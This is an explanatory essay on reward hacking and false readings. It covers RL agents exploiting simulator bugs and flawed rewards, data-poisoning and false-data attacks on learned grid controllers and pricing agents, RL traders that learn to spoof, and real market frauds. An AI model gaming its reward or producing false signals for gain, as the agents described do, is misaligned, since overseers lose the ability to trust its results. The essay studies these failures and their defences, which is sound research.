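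The closest equivalent in an energy market would be a panel owner who types in the meter reading and is paid for whatever number they enter. The study is good evidence about what happens when an agent controls the number that determines its reward, but weaker evidence about whether an agent would discover how to interfere with an instrument it doesn't control directly.

### When the simulated physics is wrong

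Sometimes the sensors in a simulation work correctly but the simulated world has a flaw. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which two teams of agents played hide-and-seek among movable boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders discovered that they could run away forever. After the designers fixed this, the seekers eventually learned to get past the hiders' forts by surfing on boxes, which only a bug in the physics engine made possible.

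In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found a similar bug in Riverraid, a game where the player flies a plane along a river. They rewarded agents for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents learned to trigger a fault that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game's clock kept running. In both games, the readings exactly matched a simulated state that no real box or plane could be in, so comparing the readings with that state would not have revealed the bug.

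In *Discovery of False Data Injection Schemes on Frequency Controllers with Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 study from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, Prasad, Hassanaly and colleagues trained an agent three times in a simulated power grid. The three trained policies scored 584, 590 and 1,085, while the best rule that repeated a single action throughout scored 584. In the highest-scoring run, the simulated grid made sudden jumps, and the researchers suspect that the agent was partly exploiting numerical instability.

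Such instability arises because a computer can't follow continuous motion. It calculates how fast things are changing now, assumes that this rate will hold for a short time, and jumps ahead. The simplest version is called explicit Euler:

new value = old value + rate of change × time step.

A cup of tea at 80 °C in a room at 20 °C cools at a rate of 10% of the remaining temperature difference per minute. With one-minute steps, the simulated tea cools to about 24 °C after 25 minutes, close to the correct 25 °C. With a single 25-minute step, the program applies the initial rate of 6 degrees a minute to the whole period, and the tea reaches −70 °C. The next step takes it to 155 °C. The swings keep growing, even though the equation describes only cooling.

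Oscillating systems are harder to simulate this way because explicit Euler adds a little energy at every step. Prasad and colleagues used it with a step of 0.01 seconds. At that step, a simulated weight bouncing once a second on a frictionless spring would gain about 0.4% in energy per step, or 48% every second, when it should gain none. The figures for a grid would be different, and damping can hide the effect, but a step that looks short may still be too long. If the reward depends on the motion, training will favour actions that make the error larger, just as it favours a meter that reads too high.

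To test the suspicion, one could replay the recorded actions with a shorter time step of 0.001 seconds, holding each action for the same simulated time as before. The spring's false gain would drop from 48% to about 4% a second. If the policy still scored close to 1,085, the jumps would probably be a real consequence of the grid equations. If the score fell sharply, much of the original result was a numerical error. It would be worth shortening the step further until the score stopped changing. Prasad and colleagues do not report such a test, so nobody can say how much of the extra 501 points was false.

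*Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) notes that some systems, such as a double pendulum balancing on a cart, are chaotic, so tiny numerical differences grow until two sound simulations no longer agree. Matching the exact path is too strict a test for these systems, and it makes more sense to compare total scores or conserved quantities such as energy.

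Their own method checks whether simulated motion obeys equations that must always hold. It located all 15 faults they had planted, provided the observations contained no noise. They also compared 350 pairs of software releases across 11 standard simulators and found no evidence that the physics had changed between releases. However, they found that Reacher, a widely used simulated robot arm, calculates part of its observation from an outdated position. If the rest of the observation is current, the whole may describe a pose the arm could never take.

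### From a test world to a real plant

A policy that exploits a numerical error in a simulator's physics would gain nothing from it in a real plant, where equipment doesn't move in steps of 0.01 seconds, and might do its job badly. But a policy that exploits a sensor's weakness could work just as well in the plant if the real sensor has the same weakness.

How often that would happen depends partly on how many plants have an exploitable instrument that also sets an agent's reward. The test worlds give no evidence of that number, because their designers put the bucket, the rug and the button there. The designers also made these easy to find, since using the rug takes one action and Metoyer's agents could press the button at any time.

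In one of the harder cases in *Modification-Considering Value Learning*, a simulated four-legged robot receives a false bonus when it moves forward while hitting the ground hard. The bonus imitates a motion sensor pushed beyond its range. Random movements rarely trigger it, but the ordinary learner found and exploited it. Agents can therefore learn to exploit false bonuses that are hard to trigger by accident, at least when they can practise in simulation for as long as they need.

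Even if a small agent doesn't exploit a flawed reward, a larger one might. Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards in four simulated tasks, including traffic control and insulin dosing. Optimising the flawed reward lowered the true reward in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it dropped suddenly as the agent's neural network grew.

Leike and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that a set of tests "can only point out the presence of a problem, not prove its absence". The test worlds show that standard learners can come to rely on false readings without anyone teaching them to. None of these experiments estimated how often this happens in practice, which would require comparing the rewards of working controllers with independent measurements at many real plants.

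## Experiments that feed false data to learned controllers and traders

In the test worlds, agents came across a false reading and earned reward from it. Security researchers instead falsify the data themselves, choosing errors that should hurt the agent's performance, and measure how much it drops.

Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning*, sort this work on power grids by whether the false data reach a model while it is learning (poisoning) or after it is finished (evasion). They found much more research on evasion, which they attribute to a common assumption that training is secure. False data can make a finished agent act badly, but an agent must still be learning to develop a preference for false data that it profits from.

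### Poisoned records and a pricing agent

*Adversarial Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-Driven Energy Pricing* (Gunn, Jang and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks on an agent that sets energy prices in microgrids, small local networks that can run apart from the main grid. The agent's customers are "prosumers", who both use and produce power.

The agent improves its policy by estimating a gradient, the direction of change that would raise its reward fastest. The estimate averages over many trajectories, which are records of an agent's observations, actions and rewards. Gunn and colleagues altered trajectories so that the estimate pointed the wrong way, using false data from only a small share of the microgrid controllers. This is possible because one extreme value can reverse an average. Suppose accurate records from 19 controllers each indicate raising a price by 1 cent, and one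 falsified record indicates cutting it by 25 cents. The average is a cut of 0.3 cents.

The attack significantly slowed the agent's learning, and larger alterations made the agent operate at a loss. Customers also had higher energy costs and peak demand, and used their batteries less. A trajectory normally contains both observations and rewards, so false data in it can mislead the agent through either. The false data evidently did not count as income, though, because Gunn and colleagues report a loss. An agent paid according to its own false records could have shown a profit while losing money.

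Their defence looks for the trajectories that influence the gradient most and excludes them from training. In the example, dropping the one false record restores the correct rise of 1 cent. The defence would probably also drop some accurate records, such as those from a heat wave, because unusual days have a large influence too. A small error that many controllers share would not stand out, and Maity and Mitra's trimmed averages have the same weakness.

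Poisoning can also reach an agent indirectly, through forecasts. Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues studied forecasting models that several parties train together without sharing raw data (*Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks*, 2026). Poisoned data raised the shared model's errors by up to 131%. They did not test a controller, but one that used such forecasts would plan with the same errors.

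### Altered readings in grid control

In *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021), Chen, Arnold and colleagues give the most detailed figures on false readings. They trained agents to regulate voltage by adjusting generators and energy storage in two simulated networks. The reward subtracts points for wasted energy, overloaded lines and voltages outside the permitted range, so scores closer to zero are better.

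After training, the researchers altered the agent's readings by up to 5%. They made some errors random and chose others to push the agent's actions as far as possible from what it would otherwise have done. They call the second test "action distortion", although it changes actions only through false readings, not by tampering with the agent's commands. The false data entered only the agent's observations, and the simulated grid always advanced from its true state.

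For comparison, they also tested a model-based controller, which works out each action from an approximate physical model of the grid.

| Network and controller | Accurate readings | Random errors | Chosen errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 buses, model-based | −0.67 | −0.71 | −0.73 |
| 6 buses, PPO | −0.13 | −3.11 | −5.91 |
| 6 buses, A2C | −0.31 | −0.76 | −3.06 |
| 39 buses, model-based | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |
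| 39 buses, PPO | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |
| 39 buses, A2C | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |

On the larger network, A2C did as well as the model-based controller when the readings were accurate. Deliberately chosen errors in the readings then reduced A2C's performance by 6.8 points and the model-based controller's by only 1.0. On the smaller network, both learned agents did better than the model-based controller before the errors were introduced and far worse afterward. In another test, which targeted a single line, false readings led PPO to charge a battery at peak demand, and the line was overloaded for more than 8 of 24 hours.

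Oddly, the table shows that PPO scored better on the larger network with random errors in its readings than with accurate ones. Each average covers 200 test samples, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Probably the trained policy was far from optimal and disturbing it sometimes helped. Some of the fragility may therefore come from poor training rather than from learned control in general.

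The same doubt applies more strongly to their second task, from the competition Learning to Run a Power Network. The agent keeps a simulated grid running by switching lines and rearranging connections. Chosen errors cut its average reward by 79%, from 202 to 42, and its average survival from 17.9 steps to 4.9. But 17.9 steps was already a poor result. A competition winner tested in the same year, on what may be a different grid, lasted 738 of a possible 864 steps.

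None of these false readings had to be physically impossible. A demand reading that is 5% too high is still plausible, and so is a temperature reading that is off by one degree. Agah and colleagues describe work in which a temperature error that small caused a large error in predicted demand. Chen and colleagues rely on small changes to avoid detection, but the residual test also depends on whether the altered readings agree with each other.

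### Does adversarial training help?

The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which the agent practises against an adversary. Agah and colleagues give the general form as

min_θ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y),

where θ stands for the model's parameters, x for its input, y for the correct output, δ for the error the adversary adds and L for the resulting loss. The adversary looks for the error that does the most damage, and training adjusts the model to keep that damage small.

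Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) report the clearest numbers for grid control in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*. However, their adversary physically disconnects power lines rather than falsifying readings, and the agent observes the damaged grid correctly.

The researchers took the winner of a 2020 round of the competition and trained it further against different adversaries. On their scale, 100 is a perfect score and 0 is the score for doing nothing in an undisturbed grid.

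| Adversary used in training | Score with no attack | With random cuts | With learned cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | −72.1 | −76.5 |
| Random cuts | 42.2 | −60.2 | −85.7 |
| Random cuts, favouring busy lines | 44.9 | −69.3 | −82.8 |
| Learned cuts | 56.3 | −24.1 | −39.0 |

Training against the learned adversary improved the results in every column. Under learned attack, the grid ran for 333 steps before a blackout instead of 46, or nearly 28 hours instead of about 4. The agent also did better with no attack. Extra practice alone probably doesn't explain this, because the agents that trained against random cuts improved by less than 4 points. Those agents also became worse at resisting the learned adversary, so training against a weak adversary can create false confidence in an agent's robustness.

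The hardened agent's score of −39.0 is still bad, and it was measured against the kind of adversary the agent had trained against. Pan and colleagues kept that adversary fixed during training and left for future work the case where both sides keep adapting. A new adversary trained against the hardened agent might find other weaknesses.

There is less detail on whether adversarial training works against false readings, but the available evidence suggests that it helps. According to Agah and colleagues, a 2022 study by Zeng, Qiu and Sun applied it to demand response, which means shifting electricity use to suit prices or the needs of the grid. Training several agents together, with different agents taking turns as the intruder, made the controller robust. In *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah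 (2024) altered the observations of a learned energy controller. Robust training reduced the impact, and some network architectures withstood the attack much better than others.

I don't expect the gains from the cut lines to carry over in full, because an agent can see a cut line and respond to it, but a false reading removes information that more training can't restore. If a reading of 100 MW could mean anything from 95 to 105, the best the agent can learn is an action that is tolerable across the whole range, which will often be worse than the right action for 100.

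### Newer work on microgrids and flexible demand

The grid experiments of 2021 used one agent and one kind of tampering at a time. In *Vulnerability Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Distributed Secondary Voltage Control in Microgrids*, Taher and Sarwat (2026) tested a team of agents that control voltage in a simulated microgrid with six local energy sources. They tested false measurements and manipulated actuators separately, and both made control worse. They also list reward feedback, along with shared measurements and communication, among the things that expose such a team to attack. Including reward feedback is a step towards the case where the false reading sets the reward, which the earlier grid studies left out.

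Batteries, buildings and vehicle chargers that respond to prices depend on data that fixed demand can ignore. Kortmann and Cramer (2026) address this issue in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* For example, a battery might buy 1 MWh at $20 and sell it later at $60, gaining $40. If false forecasts swap the two hours, it buys at $60, sells at $20 and loses $40. A building that uses the same power in both hours pays the same bill whatever the forecast. The battery's owner loses money because the market settles at true prices. If it settled at the forecast prices, the owner would lose nothing from the false forecast.

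Recent defences try to recover from false readings as well as withstand them. In *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*, Andersson and Dán (2026) continually update the probability that each sensor is compromised, and switch off sensors for which it is high. When the probability is neither high nor low, the controller makes a test move, chosen so that the result should differ depending on whether the sensor is compromised.

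Suppose a battery's gauge reads half full when the battery is empty. Ordering a short discharge would expose the error at once, because an empty battery can't deliver power. The test depends on the battery behaving differently when empty. If it responded the same way at every charge level, a gauge with a constant error would show the expected change and pass the test. Andersson and Dán's method needs a similar nonlinearity in the system.

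In simulations of a pendulum balancing on a cart, the method clearly outperformed defences that give less weight to odd readings or rely on predictions, especially during long attacks. It is not yet ready to protect a learned grid controller, because the pendulum's controller was not a reinforcement learner and the method needs some uncompromised sensors to estimate the state.

### A spoofed order is a false reading of demand

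Many traders on financial exchanges rely on the limit order book, which lists the outstanding offers to buy and sell an asset, with their prices and quantities. They read it as a measurement of demand and supply.

Spoofing means placing orders that one intends to cancel, to mislead others. Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020) describe it as providing false information about demand and supply, and note that it is illegal. Suppose traders want to buy 500 shares at about the current price, and a spoofer adds an order for 2,000 more. The order book accurately records orders for 2,500 shares, but that is five times what people want to buy. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) calls such orders "fake liquidity", which is similar to the artificial liquidity of the solar market.

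No physical law limits the size of an order the way sunlight limits a solar panel's output. A trader's money is perhaps the nearest equivalent, but a wealthy spoofer can stay well within that limit. A spoof order is false because of the trader's intention, which the order book doesn't record. Cancellation is weak evidence of spoofing because honest traders cancel constantly. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding that 95% of limit orders on Nasdaq are cancelled, half of them within a second.

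Researchers therefore lack the labels that made the penalty in SolarChain-Eval possible. *TradeGauntlet* (2026) tests compliance controls on automated traders, including ones that run on language models. It fits its simulated price response to Nasdaq data but has no outside record of which real orders were manipulative.

### Learning traders in a spoofed market

Wang and colleagues simulated markets with 28 or 65 traders. Some followed a simple rule that ignored the order book. Others learned from it, though not by RL. They used recent orders to estimate how likely an order at each price was to result in a trade, then chose the price with the highest expected gain.

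Suppose a learning trader wants a share that is worth 100 to it. From the order book, it estimates that a bid of 94 has an 80% chance of success and a bid of 97 has a 90% chance. The expected gains are 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 and 3 × 0.9 = 2.7, so the trader bids 94. A spoofer then fills the book with fake bids, which go unfilled and make low bids seem unlikely to succeed. If the estimated chance at 94 drops to 30%, the expected gain there falls to 1.8, so the trader bids 97 and pays 3 more for the same share.

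At the end of each simulation, every share pays its true value, whatever the book had shown. The false data thus reached the traders' observations but not the final valuation. The spoofed markets had these effects on the two groups' combined gains from trade:

| Market | Traders who learn from the book | Traders who ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| 28 traders | −184 | +19 |
| 65 traders | −238 | +40 |

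The learners' losses were about 1% of the largest possible total gain in the smaller market (about 18,400) and about 0.5% in the larger (about 43,500). The traders who ignored the book gained because misled traders gave them better prices.

Spoofing added only about 4 to the spoofer's own average profit. In separate runs, the spoofer bought one share, pushed up the price by spoofing, and sold. It earned an average of 206.1 in the smaller markets, compared with 201.8 for buying and selling at the same times without spoofing. In the larger markets, the figures were 50.5 and 46.3. The increase was statistically significant throughout.

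When Wang and colleagues let the traders choose their strategies again with the spoofer present, fewer chose to learn from the order book, but in most markets some still did. The book remained useful enough to outweigh the occasional deception, so a spoofer would still have traders to mislead.

Byrd reached a similar result with different traders in *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023), which covers 1,160 simulated market days. High-frequency traders who predicted prices from the order book lost money to spoofing, and larger fake orders increased their losses, up to a limit. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that spoofing was much less profitable, and less harmful to others, in markets with plenty of genuine trading interest.

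In the first tests on deep trading policies, which use neural networks to decide what to buy and sell, researchers altered the market data directly. *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents* (2023) cites several of these tests and takes a more realistic approach, in which the adversary is another learning agent that trades in the same simulated market. I hesitate to call the resulting prices false, because the adversary's purchases actually raise the price, and anyone can sell at it. Such an experiment measures how well a policy copes with a hostile competitor rather than with a faulty data feed.

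Two remedies leave the market open and make spoofing less effective. In one, the exchange hides the best few prices on each side of the order book, so a spoofer can't place fake orders as precisely. Wang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced price distortion, but that hiding too much, especially in volatile markets, also deprived honest traders of useful information. The other remedy changes the learning traders. *Learning-Based Trading Strategies in the Face of Market Manipulation* tests one version that ignores orders at the prices where fake ones are likely, and another that reads the whole book but corrects its bids for bias. The first resisted spoofing better than the original trader and was about as competitive in markets without spoofing. The second generally did better than the original with or without a spoofer.

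### Learners that gain

Some learners in these markets profit from false signals that they produce themselves. According to *TradeGauntlet*, Byrd also trained an RL trader that discovered spoofing, along with a recogniser to discourage it. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024) argue in *Spoofing and Manipulating* that any learning algorithm can learn to do this without anyone intending it, because orders that are harmless alone may be manipulative in sequence. They find that conditions on Nasdaq favour such learning.

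The trader falsifies an instrument that other traders use, and its reward is real money that it takes from them, so this is not wireheading.

In the results above, only Chen and colleagues' PPO agent did better with data that someone else had falsified, and only on the larger network with random errors. Its reward still depended on the true state of the grid, so the false readings did not directly raise it. The traders who gained in Wang and colleagues' markets did not learn from the order book, and they profited from other traders' mistakes. A learner could in principle do the same by noticing that others had been fooled, even though every share paid its true value.

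The controllers and traders in these experiments almost never gain from false data. This is weak evidence about whether false readings can be profitable, because the payoff usually depends on the true outcome and the researchers mostly choose errors meant to lower the payoff.

A different reward rule could reverse the result for the same reading. Suppose a controller must keep a voltage below 105% of its normal value, and a meter reads 3% too low. The true voltage is 106%, but the meter shows about 103%. Chen and colleagues' design penalizes the controller for the violation. If the reward were calculated from the meter reading, there would be no penalty, and an agent that saved energy by running at 106% would learn to stay there. The same could happen to a trading agent rewarded for the market value of its holdings. If it holds 10 shares and spoofing lifts the price from 100 to 103, its observed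 reward rises by 30, although it has sold nothing and the shares are worth no more than before.

Adversarial training would not protect against errors that raise an agent's reward, because it trains the agent on errors chosen to lower that reward.

SolarChain-Eval is the closest published case of a learner being rewarded for other people's false data, though its agents may simply have been indifferent to the false records. Chen and colleagues have released their simulator, which makes a more direct test possible. The test would calculate the voltage agent's reward from the altered readings, let the agent continue to learn, and keep a separate score based on the true state of the grid.

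## Cases from real markets where payment followed the meter

The controllers and traders in the false-data experiments seldom gained, mostly because their reward depended on the true outcome. Real markets often can't base payment on the true outcome, because nobody can observe how much power a factory would have used on a different day or whether an idle battery would have responded to an emergency. They pay according to a reading or a promise instead. Companies have collected such payments for energy, savings and reserve that did not exist, and a trading bot made a large paper profit from a faulty currency price. There is no sign that any of these traders was a program that learned.

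### Solar power after dark

In April 2010, the Spanish newspaper El Mundo (2010) reported that the country's solar plants had apparently fed 6,000 MWh into the grid at night in the three months to January. Solar producers received a premium of €436 per MWh, so the night-time output had earned them €2.6 million. The paper's sources suspected that some owners were running diesel generators and selling the power as solar. A columnist quoted an unnamed official who knew of one plant with a generator hidden in its shed.

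The energy regulator found no evidence of fraud, according to Renewable Energy Magazine's *Spain's National Energy Commission finds no evidence of "night-time PV fraud"*. Some meters had wrongly set clocks and recorded noon output as midnight output. Some wind farms were listed as solar plants. Other plants reported only their total output over long periods, which was hard to divide between day and night. The regulator was still examining rounding errors, which could have affected 1.1 of the 750 gigawatt-hours generated in February and March, or about 0.15%.

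These explanations affect payment differently. If a panel's clock is twelve hours off, its readings are impossible but its energy is real, and its owner is owed the full premium if the rate is the same at all hours. If the energy comes from a diesel generator, the meter can be accurate and the owner is still overpaid, because the energy isn't solar. An expert told El Mundo that the same fraud would be almost impossible to prove in daylight. A search for night-time output would therefore flag the harmless clock error but miss fraud committed during the day. The Ecologist's *Spanish nighttime solar energy fraud 'unlikely in UK'* recounts columnist George Monbiot's warning that people in Britain could buy grid power for 7 pence and sell it back as solar for 44.

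In a later Spanish case, the supplier Gesternova deliberately sold night-time energy from solar installations that had no storage. It did this repeatedly from January 2022 to March 2023, selling the energy in the day-ahead market for delivery the next day. It then bought most of it back in the intraday markets, which run closer to delivery and let companies buy back energy they can't deliver. The regulator's decision, CNMC's *Resolución del procedimiento sancionador incoado a Gesternova S.A* (2024), puts the night-time sales at 239,900 MWh, the purchases at 225,581 MWh and the profit at about €6.2 million.

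The trade resembles the virtual bidding that Xie and colleagues analysed, but it needed no false sensor data. Gesternova only had to promise power that solar panels could not produce. Day-ahead prices averaged only €0.18 per MWh above intraday prices. At that margin, buying back 225,581 MWh would have earned about €41,000, so Gesternova presumably traded when the gap was much larger. Part of the calculated profit also comes from roughly 14,000 MWh that it sold and did not buy back.

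Spain's grid operator noticed the sales because it had to arrange reserves to cover energy that would never arrive. Over eleven weeks it counted 64,127 MWh of solar power scheduled at night, 92.7% of it by Gesternova. These offers set the market price in 6% of the night hours, although the market operator thought the overall effect on prices was insignificant.

Gesternova replied that its offers broke no market rule and that other companies also exploited the price difference. The CNMC answered that the market's initial acceptance of the offers did not make them normal, since nobody could have fulfilled them. After the CNMC's first inquiry in June 2022, Gesternova stopped selling energy for the early morning but sold more for hours 21 and 22. Gesternova described these as borderline hours whose output depends on the season. The CNMC pointed out that they are dark in autumn and winter, and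 concluded that the company was trying to avoid notice.

The fine was €6 million, the legal maximum for this class of offence and slightly less than the profit. In the decision, a dissenting member proposed that Gesternova also compensate the generators it had displaced, objecting that the fine alone would leave the company with a profit. pv magazine's *Spanish company fined for selling solar power at night* (2024) reported this proposal as a requirement.

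### Paying for what would have happened

Demand-response programmes pay customers to use less electricity than usual. A meter can measure what a factory uses, but its usual use has to be estimated, and this estimate is called the baseline. According to the US federal energy regulator (FERC, 2013), the New England grid operator's day-ahead programme measured each facility's reduction against its own baseline.

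Suppose a paper mill needs 50 MW, generates 40 itself and draws 10 from the grid. While the grid operator is measuring the mill's baseline, the mill cuts its own generation to 20 MW and draws 30. It then returns to normal, draws 10, and is paid for a 20 MW reduction. The payment is based on the false assumption that the mill would otherwise have drawn 30 MW. Every meter reading is accurate, so a physics check on the meter would find nothing wrong.

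FERC's enforcement staff alleged that Rumford Paper had done essentially this. According to FERC's summary, the company curtailed its generation during the baseline period, then offered reductions every day at the minimum price, which froze the inflated baseline. In a separate case, FERC (2013) found that Lincoln Paper and Tissue had received payment for reductions it neither intended nor made.

FERC ordered Lincoln to repay $379,016 and pay a $5 million penalty, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program* (2013). It also ordered the consultancy Competitive Energy Services (CES) to repay $166,841 and pay a $7.5 million penalty, and assessed a $1.25 million penalty on its managing member, Richard Silkman. Rumford agreed to repay $2.84 million and pay a $10 million penalty. FERC's staff accepted $3.04 million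 in total because the company was bankrupt, according to Troutman Energy Report's *Rumford Paper Company Settles Market Manipulation Investigation* (2013).

CES strongly denied wrongdoing. In a statement quoted in Bangor Daily News' *Rumford mill, Portland company also face multimillion-dollar FERC fines* (2012), it argued that it had followed the programme's guidelines, explained its advice to the programme's managers, and advised its clients to do what dozens of other participants did. It added that FERC had found the programme "fatally flawed" and later ended it. Gesternova's defence was similar, and both disputes are about whether following the payment rule excuses defeating its purpose.

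Emergency reserve markets also pay for a response that usually isn't needed. The Hornsdale battery in South Australia earned money for standing ready to change its output if the grid's frequency strayed too far from 50 hertz. According to CommBar Matters' *HPR penalised $900,000 for contraventions relating to provision of back-up services*, a summary of the court judgment, the battery's operator received A$6.43 million for this service between July and November 2019, when the battery could not respond as strongly as promised.

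The cause was a firmware update by Tesla on 23 July, which raised a setting called droop from 1.7% to 3.7%. Droop is the percentage change in frequency that would call for the battery's full output, so a higher droop means a weaker response. The battery was supposed to supply 41 MW at 49.5 hertz. If it begins to respond at 49.85 hertz, the edge of the grid's normal band, the old setting gives 100 × 0.35/0.85, or 41 MW. The new setting gives 100 × 0.35/1.85, or about 19 MW. By this estimate, the market was paying for more than twice the reserve the battery could supply.

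Nobody acted on the shortfall until 9 October, 78 days after the update, when a coal plant in Queensland failed and the battery responded less than expected. Energy-Storage.news' *Hornsdale Power Reserve issued with penalty for failure to deliver contingency services* also traces the discovery to this event. Tesla corrected the setting on 14 November. By then the battery had failed to comply with 185,738 instructions from the market operator, nearly all of them to stand ready.

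The operator admitted the breaches and repaid A$3.38 million. The repayment was 53% of the money received, close to the estimated 54% shortfall in reserve, though the parties may have calculated the repayment differently. The Australian Energy Regulator (2022) announced a court penalty of A$900,000. The judge accepted that the breaches were inadvertent but criticised the operator for insufficient monitoring.

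### One instrument sets the price

Synthetix runs a platform for trading tokens that track the prices of currencies and other assets. In 2019 it executed trades at the prices reported by its own data service, even when those prices were wrong. One source began to report the Korean won at 1,000 times its real value. The service normally discarded outliers, but an earlier fault had left it with only two sources for the won, and it averaged the two.

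The average of 1 and 1,000 is 500.5. With only two sources, the service could not tell which one was wrong. A third working source would have shown which it was, and taking the median of 1, 1 and 1,000 would have given 1. The majority vote of Everitt and colleagues needs a third report for the same reason. Even with two sources, the platform could have halted trading when they disagreed so widely.

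A trading bot bought and sold the won token while the price was wrong and made a paper profit of over $1 billion in less than an hour. Users alerted the company, Synthetix, which stopped the price service and with it all trading. *Addressing Claims of Deleted Balances*, which the company published later, explains that the bot had acquired 37 million tokens tracking the cryptocurrency ether, far more than the platform's assets could cover. The bot's owner could not have cashed them out. He agreed to reverse the trades for about $40,000, which the company first described as a bug bounty and later as extortion. These are the company's accounts of the dispute, and he describes his motives differently.

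The error was enormous, but no physical law limits an exchange rate. The price was implausible because it contradicted the prices in every other market for the won. A thermometer reading can similarly be wrong without being impossible.

In April 2026, users of Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, won money on two unexpected temperature spikes in Paris. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that Météo-France, the national weather service, suspected someone had tampered with its sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport. The total bet on each of the two days was more than double the usual amount for Paris that month, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026).

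Technicians examined the data and inspected the station, and Météo-France then filed a complaint with the airport police. NPR (2026) reported that the airport's temperature had jumped while another Paris sensor showed no spike. It also reported that one trader deleted their account after meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. Internet users suggested ways someone might have heated the sensor, but as of April the authorities had confirmed none. The case is therefore strong evidence that the reading was false, but weaker evidence about who caused it or who knowingly profited.

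### Could a learner have found these openings?

Software clearly played a part in two of the cases, and in neither does the evidence indicate that it learned.

| Case | Who or what acted | The reading or promise |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish solar plants, 2010 | No culprit identified; wrong clocks and records | Impossible |
| Gesternova | A company with a deliberate strategy | Impossible |
| New England baselines | Paper mills and a consultancy | Accurate meters, false baselines |
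| Hornsdale | Firmware that changed a setting | Wrong but possible |
| Synthetix | A trading bot | Wrong, with no physical limit to break |
| Paris airport | Unknown | Apparently wrong but possible |

Synthetix describes the bot as a "front-running" program, which watched for pending price updates and traded before they took effect. A fixed rule could do this, and could also profit from the faulty won price without any training, because such a rule trades on sudden price changes.

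In these cases, the incentive was real and the checks failed. But the people who deliberately profited understood the rules before they acted, so the cases don't show that a learner would find the same loopholes unaided. They also don't show how common such loopholes are, because only the ones somebody noticed became cases.

Some of these openings would also have been harder to learn than others, and Gesternova's was probably the easiest. An RL trader free to offer solar energy at any hour would try some night-time offers while exploring. It would learn within a day whether each one paid, and the opportunity lasted for more than a year. The designer could prevent this by removing night-time offers from the available actions, but might not think to do so if the market's software accepts them.

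Inflating the baseline is harder for an agent to discover because it costs money first. The mill in the example has to buy an extra 20 MW from the grid before it receives any payment. An agent that gives most weight to immediate reward would avoid this, and one that plans further ahead would still have to connect the later payments with the earlier purchases.

Emergency reserve has the opposite timing, since payment comes long before any test of the promise. If an agent chose how much reserve to promise and its reward were the availability payment alone, every day without a test would reinforce promising more. At Hornsdale, such an agent could have collected 78 days of rewards before the coal plant failed. The Synthetix error lasted less than an hour, which is little time to learn a new strategy but plenty for a policy that already trades on price changes to exploit it. An agent that can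 only place bets has no way to warm a thermometer.

### What would make false readings unprofitable?

An independent measurement is the most direct remedy when the market pays for something that exists. The second Paris sensor helped expose the spike, and a third price source would have protected Synthetix. A second meter can't check a baseline, because nobody can measure consumption that never took place. But a meter on the mill's generator would have shown that the generator was running below normal, and regular tests of Hornsdale's response would have exposed the new setting before a power station failure did.

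Averaging several instruments reduces small errors, but one large error can still distort the result. If one of ten price sources is 1,000 times too high, the average is about 100 times too high, while the median is correct. If someone heats one of five temperature sensors by 5 °C, the average rises by 1 °C, which could decide a bet on whether the day reaches a certain temperature. The median rises at most to the next reading above it.

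Averaging over time helps against brief errors. Five extra degrees for one hour raise a 24-hour average by only about 0.2 °C, but can raise the day's maximum by the full 5. Averaging only makes a sustained error more expensive to produce, as a longer baseline period would have forced the mill to run its generator below normal for longer. Averaging prices also makes the reported price lag behind the real one, which traders can exploit. Front-running bots were already profiting from the delay before each Synthetix update, and a slower price would have given them more to exploit.

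Recovering the money afterwards makes the final payment follow the true outcome, provided someone discovers the error and the recipient can still pay. Synthetix could reverse its trades because the profits had not left the platform. Recovery can fall short when the recipient goes bankrupt, as Rumford did.

Repayment alone is also a weak deterrent, because a trader who is sometimes caught loses only the false gains and keeps them the rest of the time. Suppose the gain is g, the chance of being caught is p, and a trader who is caught repays g and also pays a penalty F. On average, cheating pays if (1 − p)g is greater than pF. The two are equal when

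p = g/(g + F).

The lower this figure is, the less often a regulator needs to catch the trader. If we treat each repayment as the gain, the amounts FERC ordered or accepted give very different results.

| Company | Gain | Penalty beyond repayment | Chance of being caught at which cheating breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| CES | $0.17 million | $7.5 million | 2% |
| Lincoln | $0.38 million | $5 million | 7% |
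| Rumford, as agreed | $2.84 million | $10 million | 22% |
| Rumford, after bankruptcy | $2.84 million | $0.2 million | 93% |

Gesternova was fined €6 million on a profit of about €6.2 million and did not have to repay the profit separately. Leaving aside legal costs and damage to its reputation, it would have made money on the trade even if it had been certain to be caught. The maximum fine is a fixed sum, so it deters less as the possible gain grows. The dissenting member's proposal would have solved part of this problem by adding compensation to the fine.

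The timing of a penalty matters as much as its size for a learning agent. The CNMC reached its decision in October 2024, almost three years after the first of the sales it penalised. An agent rewarded for its daily trading profit would not have had the fine in its training data. The company could subtract the expected penalty from the agent's reward in advance, but it would have to know which trades were illegitimate.

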